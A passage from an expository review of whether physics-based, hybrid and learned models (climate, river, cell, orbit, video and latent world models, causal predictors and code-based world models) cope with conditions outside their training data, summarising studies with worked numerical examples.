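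The climate hardly changes over the two weeks or so that a weather forecast covers, so a more relevant test for a forester planning for 2090 is whether a learned model can simulate a warmer world. Early results were discouraging. *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models* (2018) put a neural network inside a climate model to represent processes too small for the model's grid, such as individual clouds. Trained only on the present climate, the network failed when the researchers warmed the sea surface by 4 °C, and the simulated tropical rain belt blurred. A version trained on both climates did well in both and at temperatures in between.

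NeuralGCM is a more recent hybrid. A physical core calculates the large-scale movement of air, and a neural network trained on past weather adds the effects of whatever the core leaves out. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) tested it with seas 1, 2 and 4 °C warmer. The short-term response resembled that of a physics-based climate model, but the simulated climate slowly drifted. After 34 years, the run with seas 1 °C warmer had drifted about 0.25 °C from a steady response.

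In *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) ran a later version of NeuralGCM many times, with warming of up to 4 °C. In most regions the sea surface rarely varies by more than 2 °C from year to year, so the larger increases were well outside the training data. The model's average changes in temperature and rainfall were similar to those of physics-based models, as were the main features of its circulation in the lower atmosphere. Higher up, its warming and winds differed from theirs.

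This is much better than the 2018 result, and the physical core probably explains some of the improvement, because the equations for moving air are the same in a warmer world. But the core cannot correct all of the network's errors. Clouds and radiation strongly affect temperatures high in the atmosphere, and NeuralGCM leaves both to the network. Its developers expect it to need training data from simulated warmer climates and a physical treatment of radiation. Nobody has measured a world with seas 4 °C warmer, so the tests show only that the hybrid agrees with physics-based models, which could share an error.

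### Rivers, and a law that can get in the way

Hydrologists predict a river's flow from the rain and temperature in its catchment. A conventional model tracks water through stores such as snow and soil. The main learned alternative is a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which carries a set of internal numbers from one day to the next and learns how much of each to keep, change or pass on. Those numbers can come to act like stores of water, but the network's design doesn't require this.

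In *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, Frame and colleagues (2022) tested whether deep learning networks fail on floods rarer than those in their training data. They left the rarest floods out of training and compared the networks with two conventional models, including the US National Water Model. The networks remained more accurate on the extreme floods.

An ordinary LSTM can predict river flows that violate conservation of water. *Capabilities of Deep Learning Models on Learning Physical Relationships* (2021) gave a trained network weather data with no rain. The network still predicted some flow, which responded to warmer and colder years, but the water going in and the water coming out did not balance. The response to temperature is mildly encouraging for climate projections, but it is weak evidence because a network can respond plausibly to a warm year and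 still be wrong about the larger, lasting warming of a new climate.

*MC-LSTM* (2021) introduced a network that must conserve mass. Paredes Quiñones, Zortea and Martins (2021) explain in *Fast-Slow Streamflow Model Using Mass-Conserving LSTM* that it treats rain as water to divide among stores, while other inputs only control how the water moves. The network learns what fraction goes to each store and what fraction each store releases, but the total amount of water stays the same. Suppose 10 mm of rain falls and the network puts 6 mm in a fast store and 4 mm in a slow one. If it then releases half of the water in the fast store and a tenth of the water in the slow one, 3.4 mm reaches the river and the other 6.6 mm stays in the stores.

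Frame and colleagues found that the mass-conserving network was less accurate on extreme floods than the unconstrained LSTM, even though water is conserved in every flood. The mass-conserving network still did well compared with the conventional models.

Errors in the rainfall data are a plausible reason. If 80 mm falls in a cloudburst and the gauges record 50, a network that conserves mass has 30 mm too little water, because it applies the law to the wrong rainfall total. An unconstrained network can learn that very high readings tend to come before floods larger than the readings imply. One of the four premises behind the case for causal models was that the inputs are known, and a strict constraint makes a model depend more on that premise.

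### What do biological rules add in cells?

Biologists want to predict how a cell's gene activity will change after a drug or genetic edit that nobody has tried. Some use networks trained on data from large numbers of cells. Others add equations for known biochemistry, hoping these will still hold for new treatments. Stańczak and Niazi (2026), in *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells*, looked for evidence that the equations improve such predictions and found no study that isolates their effect.

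Large networks have not been clearly better. In one comparison that Stańczak and Niazi cite, none of seven deep-learning models beat simple baselines, such as adding the known effects of two single edits to predict their combined effect. Some newer models beat the baselines. Several of these use equations for how a cell's state changes over time, but they learn the equations' structure from data instead of taking it from biology.

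If a model with biological rules wins a contest, the rules may not be the reason. Stańczak and Niazi therefore ask for four controls, all trained on the same data with the same computing budget:

| Control | How it differs from the full model | What an equally good result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Network of equal size | Has as many adjustable parameters but no biological rules | The gain came from having more parameters |
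| Learned dynamical model | Has equations for change over time, with a structure learned from data | Any equations for change would do |
| Rewired rules | Keeps the form of the equations but connects the wrong molecules | The constraint helped, but its biological content did not |
| Simulator outputs only | Runs the biological simulator separately and gives its results to an ordinary network | The simulator is informative, but building it into the network adds nothing |

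The equal-size control matters because the biological part of a hybrid can be tiny. Stańczak and Niazi propose an experiment on how cells respond to a build-up of misfolded proteins. Their model has 6,365 trainable parameters, of which at most 16 describe biochemistry or the action of a drug. Without the control, nobody could tell whether any success came from those 16 parameters or from the rest.

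To measure the gain, they first put each model's error on a common scale:

S = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − smallest achievable error)

The baseline is a trivial prediction, such as no change, and the smallest achievable error reflects noise in the measurements. The gain from biological rules is the full model's S minus the strongest control's S. The researchers must choose that control before they open the test data. Suppose the baseline error is 1.0 and the smallest achievable error is 0.4. A full model with an error of 0.55 has an S of 0.75, and a control with an error of 0.61 has an S of 0.65. The gain is 0.10, less than the 0.25 that the proposal requires.

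Nobody has run this experiment yet. Stańczak and Niazi chose a favourable case, with well-known connections and molecules that biologists can measure directly. Failure would therefore be strong evidence against the value of biological rules for this kind of prediction, while success would show only that they can help in one well-understood system.

Ecologists could also use the rewired control to test whether mechanism or rigidity explains their models' performance. For example, they could run PHENOFIT with frost damage linked to the wrong stage of leaf development.

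### What the three fields have in common

No single ranking of physical and learned models holds across the three fields. The most consistent pattern is that learned models do better when their training data cover many different settings. FourCastNet predicted strong cyclones in one ocean after training on those in another. One of the newer cell models improved most when its data came from many kinds of cell. The river result may have a similar explanation, because a flood that is unprecedented on one river can resemble past floods on others. In the cherry-blossom study, a process-based model also improved when the researchers fitted it to contrasting climates together.

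This may also explain why learned models look better here than correlative models did in ecology. A weather network trains on the whole globe at six-hour steps, so it can learn how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. A species distribution model has perhaps a few hundred records of where a tree grows, and it predicts presence directly from climate. The weakness of correlative models in the pollen and acacia tests may therefore be due as much to sparse data as to the lack of causal mechanisms.

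A forester could benefit from the same effect. Much of the heat expected in Switzerland in the 2090s already occurs further south, and a model trained on forests across several continents could learn from it. But outside a few experiments, no forest has grown in air with as much carbon dioxide as the 2090s may bring. No other region can provide data for that part of the forecast, so a model needs either the right equations or a correlation that happens to hold.

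## Do opaque networks learn mechanisms on their own?

Neural networks sometimes learn the mechanism behind their data, but accurate predictions don't show that they have. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved that an agent that copes with a wide enough range of changes must have learned the causes in its environment. In experiments, though, networks have predicted orbits and moving balls well without learning the laws that govern them. A network that had learned the right causes would be a mechanistic model that people cannot read. The main reason to prefer explicit equations would then be that people can check them.

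### What a robust agent must know

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that knows how its environment has changed and must make a decision. The changes are interventions, which may fix a variable at some value, shift it by a set amount, or alter it by any other rule that doesn't depend on the remaining variables. Random mixtures of interventions are also allowed.

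Suppose the agent makes the best possible decision after every such change. Richens and Everitt prove that an observer who sees these decisions, and knows how much each outcome is worth, can work out the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects the outcome. The agent's decisions therefore contain a causal model, however the agent was designed or trained.

An invented example shows how the proof works. An agent chooses between spruce and oak. Spruce is worth 1 if there is no beetle outbreak and 0 if there is one, while oak is worth 0.6 either way. The observer wants to know p, the probability that a dry summer leads to an outbreak.

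1. The observer makes the summer dry and lets the beetles respond naturally. The agent chooses oak, so p must be at least 0.4.
2. The observer makes the summer dry and also prevents an outbreak. The agent chooses spruce.
3. The observer mixes the two settings, using the natural one with probability q. Spruce is now worth 1 − pq on average, and oak is still worth 0.6.
4. The observer raises q from 0 until the agent switches to oak. At that point 1 − pq = 0.6, so p = 0.4/q. A switch at q = 0.57 means that p is about 0.7.

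Next the observer makes the summer wet and lets the beetles respond naturally. If the agent now chooses spruce, the chance of an outbreak in a wet summer is at most 0.4, so dry summers must make outbreaks more likely. To find the exact chance in wet summers, the observer would mix in forced outbreaks instead of prevented ones. An agent that knew only how often dry summers and outbreaks occur together would switch its choice at the wrong point whenever the correlation differed from the causal effect.

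Real agents make mistakes, so a second theorem allows for some regret, the value an agent loses compared with the best decision. The observer then recovers an approximate causal model. This model may miss weak causal links, and its error grows in proportion to the regret while the regret is small. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to make nearly optimal decisions after these changes.

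The theorems need several assumptions. The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves, because if oak were always best, the agent could ignore beetles. The decision must also leave the environment unchanged, which rules out a forester who plants so much spruce that beetles multiply. Richens and Everitt expect that this condition can be dropped. The most demanding assumption is that the agent performs well under interventions on every variable that affects the outcome, including variables it cannot observe.

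The proof shows that a robust agent must have causal knowledge, but not that any trained network is robust. Similarly, someone who can cross a city quickly whichever roads are closed must know the street layout, but a commuter who drives one route every day may not. Richens and Everitt also point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data don't determine. A larger network trained on the same data has the same limit.

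### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents that can achieve many goals in one unchanging environment. Here the world model gives the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state.

The method again offers the agent a choice. Suppose a robot pushes a door that opens 70% of the time. The observer lets it succeed over 100 pushes either if the door opens at most r times or if it opens more than r times. The robot's first action commits it to one of these options. A capable robot picks "more than r" when r is low and switches to "at most r" when r reaches about 70, so the observer can estimate the probability from the value of r at which it switches.

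If the true probability is P, the error in the recovered value is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is its maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.11 for n = 51 and 0.03 for n = 501. An agent that succeeds at longer goals must therefore have a more accurate world model.

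The guarantee is weak for rare events. With P = 0.001, n = 501 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.002, twice the true probability. Such an agent could treat a one-in-a-thousand accident as impossible and still meet the definition of competence.

Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The average error in the recovered probabilities was still low, and it shrank as the agents mastered longer goals. They also proved that an agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need a world model.

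This result requires an agent to have less causal knowledge than the 2024 one does. If two variables always change in the same step, an agent can plan well without knowing which causes the other, and its plans will go wrong only when something changes one variable without the other. The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the whole state and that the probabilities never change, so it does not cover a forest whose mechanisms shift with the climate.

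### Predicting orbits without gravity

Neither theorem establishes what ordinary training produces. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with planetary orbits. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that falls with the square of the distance. The paper tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's force law.

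Researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It had 109 million parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions in new solar systems.

The researchers then trained it a little further on a new task, predicting the force on each planet. A network that had learned Newton's law should need only a few examples. After seeing 1% of the true values, this one predicted the forces in our solar system poorly. The researchers trained it further on 10,000 solar systems, then searched for the formula that best matched its force predictions in each of five samples. They found five different formulas, all nonsensical. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is a mass. A comparison model that received the true masses,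 velocities and relative positions recovered the correct law every time.

Missing information may explain part of this failure. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but light and heavy planets follow almost the same path, so positions reveal little about mass. That doesn't explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance, which the positions do reveal.

A test with the board game Othello suggests that such networks instead learn only as much as their training task requires. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on game records until their top choice of next move was legal about 90% of the time or more. When they trained a network further to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but still got the set of legal moves right.

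*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the orbit failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. The network started with no information about which bins were neighbours and learned this only partly, and without accurate distances it could not compute gravity. Liu and colleagues gave their networks continuous coordinates, added noise during training to stop small errors from building up, and found that the networks learned ellipses.

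To get forces, they also had to limit how much of the past the network could use. Over a short interval Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²

If a planet moves from 10 to 12 along a line, it will reach 14 without a force, and 13 if the last term is −1. A network that sees only two positions therefore has to work out the acceleration, while one that sees 100 can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. Liu and colleagues checked how well a simple linear formula could read each quantity from the networks' internal activity:

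| Positions the network can use | Variation in force explained | Variation in ellipse measurements explained |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 99.9% | About 90% |
| 100 | About 90% | About 99.8% |

The network that saw 100 positions predicted familiar orbits more accurately because a long record averages out noise. Choosing the more accurate network on those orbits would have meant rejecting the one that computes forces. Similarly, the plant model that best fit the Australian data did worst abroad.

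Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to cope better with radically new situations, but they did not test this. One test would be to knock a planet off course. Within two steps, the force-based network would be using only positions from the new orbit, while the other network would still be fitting an ellipse to a mixture of old and new positions. The study does show that an ordinary transformer can learn a mechanism, although the researchers knew the law and chose the restriction to match it.

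### Video models and the laws of motion

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested extrapolation more directly in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. They trained video models on simulations of simple events, such as a ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball falling. Each model saw the first three frames and generated the rest. They then measured the balls' speeds in the generated video.

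For the rolling ball, a model trained on 3 million videos had an average speed error of 0.012 within the training range, close to the measurement error of 0.010. For speeds and sizes outside the range, the error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. More data of the same kind did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. For a mid-sized model, that error was 0.433 after training on 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after 3 million.

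The errors suggest that the models copied the most similar training examples. When the training videos contained only slow and fast balls, a ball that started at a medium speed tended to slow down or speed up. A model trained on fast balls moving in both directions sometimes made a slow ball reverse. A model trained on red balls and blue squares turned every blue ball into a square.

These were small models trained from scratch, and commercial video models have since become much more convincing. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) reports that Google's Veo 3 can show a basketball bouncing downstairs in a way consistent with gravity and momentum. But *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) cautions that an apple in such a video may fall either because the model has learned the physics or because the text prompt asked for a falling apple.

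The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that current video models capture regularities that accompany physical behaviour but do not enforce physical laws. This doesn't settle whether they have learned those laws. In the river studies, a network that was not constrained to conserve water predicted extreme floods better than one that was.

### World models that do not track the world

Video models mostly predict what happens next without choosing actions. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) examined systems that also act. A latent world model compresses each observation into a short list of numbers and predicts how the list will change after an action. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) calls such models explicit because they contain a separate part for simulating the future. But that part consists of learned weights,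 so people cannot read its rules as they could read equations.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three such systems, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, on three simple simulated machines. In one task, CartPole, the system moves a cart to swing a pole upright. The researchers ran each world model forward through a recorded series of actions, then compared its predicted numbers with those it produced from the real observations. A perfect model would score 100%. For CartPole, the scores ten steps ahead were:

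| World model | Given the exact state | Given images | Given images and true speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 63.8% | 37.9% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 29.6% | 80.8% |
| LeWM | 100.0% | 96.7% | 99.6% |

When the systems worked from images, none of them both modelled the dynamics accurately and solved the task. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could solve tasks despite poor predictions. LeWM predicted well over ten steps but failed to swing the pole up, which takes much longer than ten steps. When given the exact state instead of images, all three predicted well ten steps ahead and solved CartPole, so the failure depends on the form of the input.

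Part of the problem is that a single image doesn't show speed. Supplying the true speeds greatly improved TD-MPC2's predictions but did not help DreamerV3. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also scrambled the exact state with a reversible function, which preserved all the information. LeWM still solved the task after one layer of scrambling but failed after two. A network can therefore fail to learn a mechanism because of the form of its data, even when the data contain all the information needed.

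These results don't contradict the theorem about general agents, because DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned a single task at a time and the theorem covers agents that can pursue many goals. The parts of the system that choose and evaluate actions may also encode the dynamics, so anyone who inspected only the part labelled "world model" could misjudge what the system has learned. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples from simple, deterministic machines and do not claim that every latent world model fails this way.

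### Can broad training data make novelty rare?

Most of these failures involve small networks and narrow data. A network trained on enough of the world might rarely receive inputs unlike its training data. Whether conditions are out of distribution depends on the dataset, so broader data can turn extrapolation into interpolation, even if the network never learns a law.

Kang and colleagues found good evidence for this in a second experiment. They built scenes from a red ball and four of eight types of object, which gives 70 possible combinations. They held back ten combinations for testing and asked people to mark videos that looked physically impossible:

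| Combinations in training | Impossible videos, familiar combinations | Impossible videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

The number of videos grew along with the number of combinations, but the extra videos alone probably don't explain the gain, because the model trained on six combinations already did well on familiar scenes. Network size also mattered, since a smaller model trained on all 60 combinations produced impossible videos 24% of the time on new combinations.

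The gain came from more varied training data. A hundredfold increase in videos of balls at the same speeds had not reliably improved the results. Models also did much better on new speeds that fell between those in the training data than on speeds outside that range. The weather results follow the same pattern. GraphCast predicted record rain in Dubai, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. By 2026, the best AI ensembles were forecasting record heat better than the leading physics ensemble.

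Even broad data cannot cover every combination of conditions, because forty conditions that can each be present or absent combine in about 1.1 trillion ways. A network doesn't need to train on all of them, since the model trained on 30 combinations produced plausible videos for 82% of the new scenes. But that success depends on the parts interacting as they did in the training data, and a rare interaction between drought, beetles and a new disease may have effects unlike those of any one of them alone.

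Varied training data can also help a network learn causes, just as irrigated plots helped separate water from temperature in the tree example. Richens and Everitt argue that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, because it cannot adapt to all of them without one. *World Models* describes it as an open question whether watching video is enough or a system must also act and see the consequences.

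A good score on a test that looks unfamiliar could therefore mean that the network has learned a mechanism or that its training data contained something similar. Researchers need to know what was in the data to tell which is true, so Kang and colleagues trained their models from scratch. The difference may not matter for a forecast within the range of the data, but it matters more for a planner, which is prone to exploiting the model's errors wherever the data have gaps.

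## Do AI systems given explicit causal structure cope better with novelty?

Explicit causal structure has helped AI systems cope with novelty in small simulated worlds whose rules can be written as code, but it did not help in a large test on real data. Researchers have restricted predictors to inputs that cause the outcome, had language models write a world's rules as code, and added causal modules to neural world models. Writing rules as code has produced the most encouraging results so far, but those results come from worlds that researchers built to have readable rules.

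### Predicting from causes alone

A predictor that uses only the causes of an outcome should stay accurate in new domains if those causes affect the outcome the same way everywhere. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 tasks with real data, such as predicting income, unemployment, diabetes and deaths in hospital. Each dataset is divided into domains, such as racial groups in the diabetes task. They trained models on some domains and tested them on others.

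For each task, they sorted the inputs by their relation to the outcome. Of the 25 inputs for diabetes, they counted only sex, education, marital status and past smoking as clear causes. A broader set, with 17 inputs in total, also included ones such as obesity and diet, which affect diabetes but which people may also change after a diagnosis. Six inputs, including high blood pressure and heart disease, were effects of diabetes.

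In one study, researchers trained about 42,000 models, from ensembles of decision trees to neural networks. In all 16 tasks, models that used every input were the most accurate, within the margin of error, in both familiar and new domains. In seven tasks, they also lost significantly less accuracy in the new domain than models that used only causal inputs. The causal models kept their accuracy better in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, where they predicted the most common outcome for everyone.

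In all five tasks where the inputs included effects of the predicted outcome, adding those effects to the causes improved accuracy in new domains. This is especially surprising because effects ought to be unreliable inputs. For example, a new blood-pressure drug could weaken the link between blood pressure and diabetes without changing who has diabetes.

None of this contradicts the theory. In Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, as in the anchor regression example, causal inputs did better only when the shift was strong. Nastl and Hardt doubt that ordinary datasets meet the theory's assumptions. Even causal effects can vary from place to place. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but did much less in California.

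### Mislabelled causes, hidden causes and mild shifts

Critics have questioned whether the causal inputs were really causes. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, looked at how each input's relation to the outcome changed between domains. The relation changed most for many of the supposed causes, including race and place of birth in the income data. Many non-causal inputs had stable relations to the outcome, which helps explain why models gained from using them.

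Nastl and Hardt partly anticipated this objection. They removed causal inputs one at a time and tried 500 random subsets of inputs for each task. Almost none beat the full set. The exception was a task about whether a student will answer a question correctly, where leaving out the skill being tested improved accuracy in new domains, even though that skill is almost certainly a cause. These checks make a single labelling mistake an unlikely explanation. They are weaker evidence against several mistakes at once, because 500 subsets are a tiny fraction of the more than 33 million possible with 25 inputs.

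Relabelling can't help if the important causes are missing from the data. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) attribute failures in new domains to hidden causes that affect both the inputs and the outcome and that differ between domains. Suppose trees in every region grow faster with more water, but the wetter regions have poorer soil. A model fitted to all the regions together, without soil data, may predict slower growth with more water. In a simulation of this kind, ordinary regression and three methods designed for new domains all learned the wrong trend. Adding an input that carried information about the hidden cause improved the predictions. In the tree example, that input could be the presence of a wildflower that grows only on poor soil, which would help the model predict growth even though the flower doesn't affect the trees.

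The shifts may also have been too mild for causal inputs to pay off. Machlanski and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated outcome

y = ax + sbr + noise

where x is the causal input, r stands for the other inputs and s is 1 in training. If there is one r, a and b are 1, and x, r and the noise are independent with variance 1, the mean squared errors in a new domain are:

| Value of s in the new domain | Model with all inputs | Model with the causal input only |
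|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 5 | 2 |

Leaving out the non-causal input improves predictions only if its link to the outcome weakens by more than half. If that link reverses, the model that uses all inputs does very badly.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) argues that many popular tests contain no harmful shift of this kind. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that tells cows from camels by whether the animal stands on grass or sand. If the test photographs also show cows on grass, this shortcut will improve the model's score. When a test does contain harmful shifts, its average score can still hide them. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*,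 found that pooling different kinds of test example can make accuracy in familiar and new conditions appear to rise together.

These replies explain the result but don't refute it. Someone with an ordinary dataset and no reason to expect a drastic change should probably use every input. A forester planning for 2090 has reason to expect one, but also has to deal with hidden causes.

### Training a network to find stable features

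Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, trains a network to find stable features in data such as photographs, where the possible causes aren't already listed. Features count as stable if the same classifier works best on them in every training environment. The practical version penalises the network whenever multiplying its output by a number other than 1 would improve its performance in at least one training environment.

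The standard test uses coloured handwritten digits. The label depends on the digit's shape but is wrong a quarter of the time, so shape alone can give at most 75% accuracy. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in another, but only 10% in the test. Ordinary training favours colour because it predicts the label better than shape does in the training data.

Reported accuracy for IRM on this test varies widely. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) reports 66.8%, close to the ceiling. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) cites results from DomainBed, a benchmark that compares methods under common conditions, in which no method, including ordinary training, exceeded 10.5%. Much of the gap probably comes from how researchers choose settings such as the size of the penalty. Choosing the settings that give the highest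 accuracy in familiar environments favours networks that use colour.

IRM has also done poorly in fair comparisons on more realistic data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who created DomainBed in 2020, found that no method consistently beat ordinary training on images. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found clear gains on medical data only when the misleading correlation was extreme, and even then the methods performed far worse than a model that ignored it. Nastl and Hardt tested IRM and four related methods on the eight tasks with enough training domains, and none beat standard models that used the broader set of causal inputs. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reports that IRM's performance depends on the amount of data and on how common and how strong the misleading correlation is.

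Later methods have improved on IRM. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* chooses environments during training, which raised IRM's accuracy on the coloured digits to 72.3%. This matches the accuracy achieved with the best hand-picked environments, though on a problem designed for such methods. *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) selects inputs that predict well on average and about equally well in every environment, and reports higher accuracy in new domains than competing methods.

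*CAFE* (2026) uses a rough causal structure as a preference, not a strict rule, when it constructs new inputs from existing ones. On US survey data, its models kept 91.4 to 95.2% of their performance when moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. This is encouraging, but a model that always predicts the most common outcome may also keep nearly all of its accuracy and still be useless. It is more informative that, in two of the three moves, a competing method that built inputs from correlations did worse than a model using the raw data.

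*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why methods like IRM perform worse than ordinary training. The stable inputs often can't be identified from the data, and they may predict poorly in the target domain. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) gives an artificial example of the trade-off between stability and accuracy. An ordinary predictor errs 1% and 4% of the time in its two training domains but 49% in a new one, while a causal predictor errs 20% of the time in all three. A third predictor, which neither uses only causes nor minimises training error, does nearly as well as possible in every domain.

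Kostin and colleagues use causal knowledge to shortlist predictors, then choose among them using a few labelled cases from the new domain. Suppose researchers want to predict skin cancer in a population with a different skin tone. They know that one symptom will look different in that population but are unsure about another, so they prepare one model with the uncertain symptom and one without. For linear models, Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of cases needed to choose grows roughly as 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between the two models' errors. A difference of 0.01 therefore takes about ten times as many cases as a difference of 0.1. Large shifts between domains tend to increase this difference, so causal knowledge is most useful when the shift is large. Because the method needs labelled cases from the new domain, a hospital could use it by collecting a few dozen from a new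 population, but a forester could not use it to make predictions for 2090.

### Writing the rules as code

Choosing a predictor's inputs can only remove information, but writing a world model as code adds information, because a rule such as "mining stone requires a pickaxe" applies to any number of stones in any place.

Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *One Life to Learn*, built a system called OneLife that works out the rules of a survival game from a single playthrough. The player gathers wood and stone, makes tools and fights zombies, some of which move at random. OneLife works as follows:

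1. A language model plays the game once and tries to discover as many rules as possible. It receives no score and no goal.
2. A program compares the state of the game before and after each action and lists every change, such as one more stone in the player's inventory.
3. For each change, a language model writes a candidate rule in Python. The rule has a condition, such as facing a stone while holding a pickaxe, and an effect, such as gaining one stone.
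4. A fitting procedure gives every rule a weight, so that the rules together assign the highest possible probability to what happened. Wrong rules end up with weights near zero.
5. To predict the next state, the system finds the rules whose conditions hold and combines their predictions.

If several rules predict the same thing, the probability of a particular result v is proportional to

φ₁(v)^θ₁ × φ₂(v)^θ₂ × …

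where φ is the probability that a rule gives to v and θ is the rule's weight. Suppose one rule gives a zombie an 80% chance of stepping towards the player and a 20% chance of staying put, and another rule gives the reverse. With weights of 1, both results get 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the combined forecast is 50% each. If the zombies in the playthrough mostly approached, fitting lowers the second rule's weight. At zero, the forecast is 80% to 20%. Each rule predicts only what it changes, so a bad rule about zombies does not spoil predictions about stone.

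Khan and colleagues tested whether the finished model could pick the true next state from 7 to 11 candidates, where the false ones broke a rule of the game. OneLife did best, but it ranked the true state first only 18.7% of the time. The rate was 13.0% without the weights, 10.8% with the fitting method of an earlier system, PoE-World, and 8.5% for guessing. WorldCoder, which writes one large program and assumes that nothing happens by chance, never ranked the true state first.

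They also had the model compare two plans in each of three situations, and it chose the better plan every time. Random guessing would do that one time in eight, so this is weak evidence. In one situation, the player could fight two zombies at once or make a sword first. The model predicted a reward of 2.03 for making the sword first, close to the true 2.0, but it predicted 1.67 for fighting immediately, when the true reward was 1.0. A planner that searched thousands of plans would have many more chances to choose a bad one because of an error that large.

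These tests measure learning from little data more than extrapolation, because the rules of the game stayed the same. The language model may also have already known some of the rules. Khan and colleagues left the game's specific rules out of the instructions, but the original game has been public since 2021.

### More objects and harder goals

In *ExoPredicator*, Liang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested coded rules more directly on unfamiliar tasks. Their system controls a simulated robot in five small worlds, where it must make coffee, water plants, boil water, topple dominoes or steer a ball with fans. Much of what happens in these worlds continues without the robot. Once the robot switches on a burner, for instance, it can do something else while the water heats. The system therefore learns rules that each specify a condition, an effect and a delay.

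A language model first suggests true-or-false facts worth tracking, such as whether a fan faces the ball. The system groups together moments when the same facts changed, and the language model proposes a few possible rules for each group. The system then scores each rule L by

p(data | L) × p(L)

The first factor is high if the rule explains what the robot saw, and the second is higher for shorter rules. The robot plans with the highest-scoring rules, tries the plan and learns from any failure. The method needs the language model's suggestions because a single rule could have up to 2⁵⁰ possible conditions, too many to score. Those suggestions are less reliable in unusual worlds, so the system also needs the scoring.

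Liang and colleagues trained the system on one or two tasks per world, each with one demonstration, and tested it on 50 others with more objects and more complex goals. It solved nearly all the tasks with coffee, dominoes and fans, and over 80% of those with plants and boiling water. A reinforcement learning system without an explicit world model did much worse, even with 1,000 training tasks and about 1,000 times as much practice.

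They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model in 2025, choose the robot's actions directly. It did well at making coffee when it had a demonstration to copy, since harder versions of that task mostly involve pouring more cups. It did much worse when it had to discover a rule, such as that a plant grows only when the watering jug matches the colour of its pot.

This comparison does not isolate the benefit of code, because ExoPredicator could practise on the training tasks and revise its rules, while Gemini was given only the demonstrations. A language model that also practised, and kept its conclusions as notes rather than code, might have found the colour rule too. Newer models may also need less help.

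ExoPredicator's failures in the boiling task show how a coded model goes wrong. Water spills if the tap runs with no jug under it, or if the jug is already full. The system learned only the first rule, so its plans could follow logically from its model and still overfill the jug. The model was missing a cause, as was the tree model without a heat term that failed at 18 degrees.

### Adding a causal module to a neural world model

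Code can only model a world that can be described in words or symbols. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (Ding, Lai and colleagues, 2026) instead adds causal structure to latent world models that learn from images. The added module, CausalVAE, turns the list of numbers representing each image into variables that can influence one another, and a learned matrix A records the strength of each influence.

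The module's causal graph must not contain loops, so training adds the penalty

tr(exp(A ∘ A)) − d

where A ∘ A squares every entry of the matrix, tr adds up the diagonal of the result and d is the number of variables. With two variables, the penalty is zero if only one influences the other. If each influences the other with strength 1, it is about 1.09. Training therefore pushes the matrix towards influences that run in one direction.

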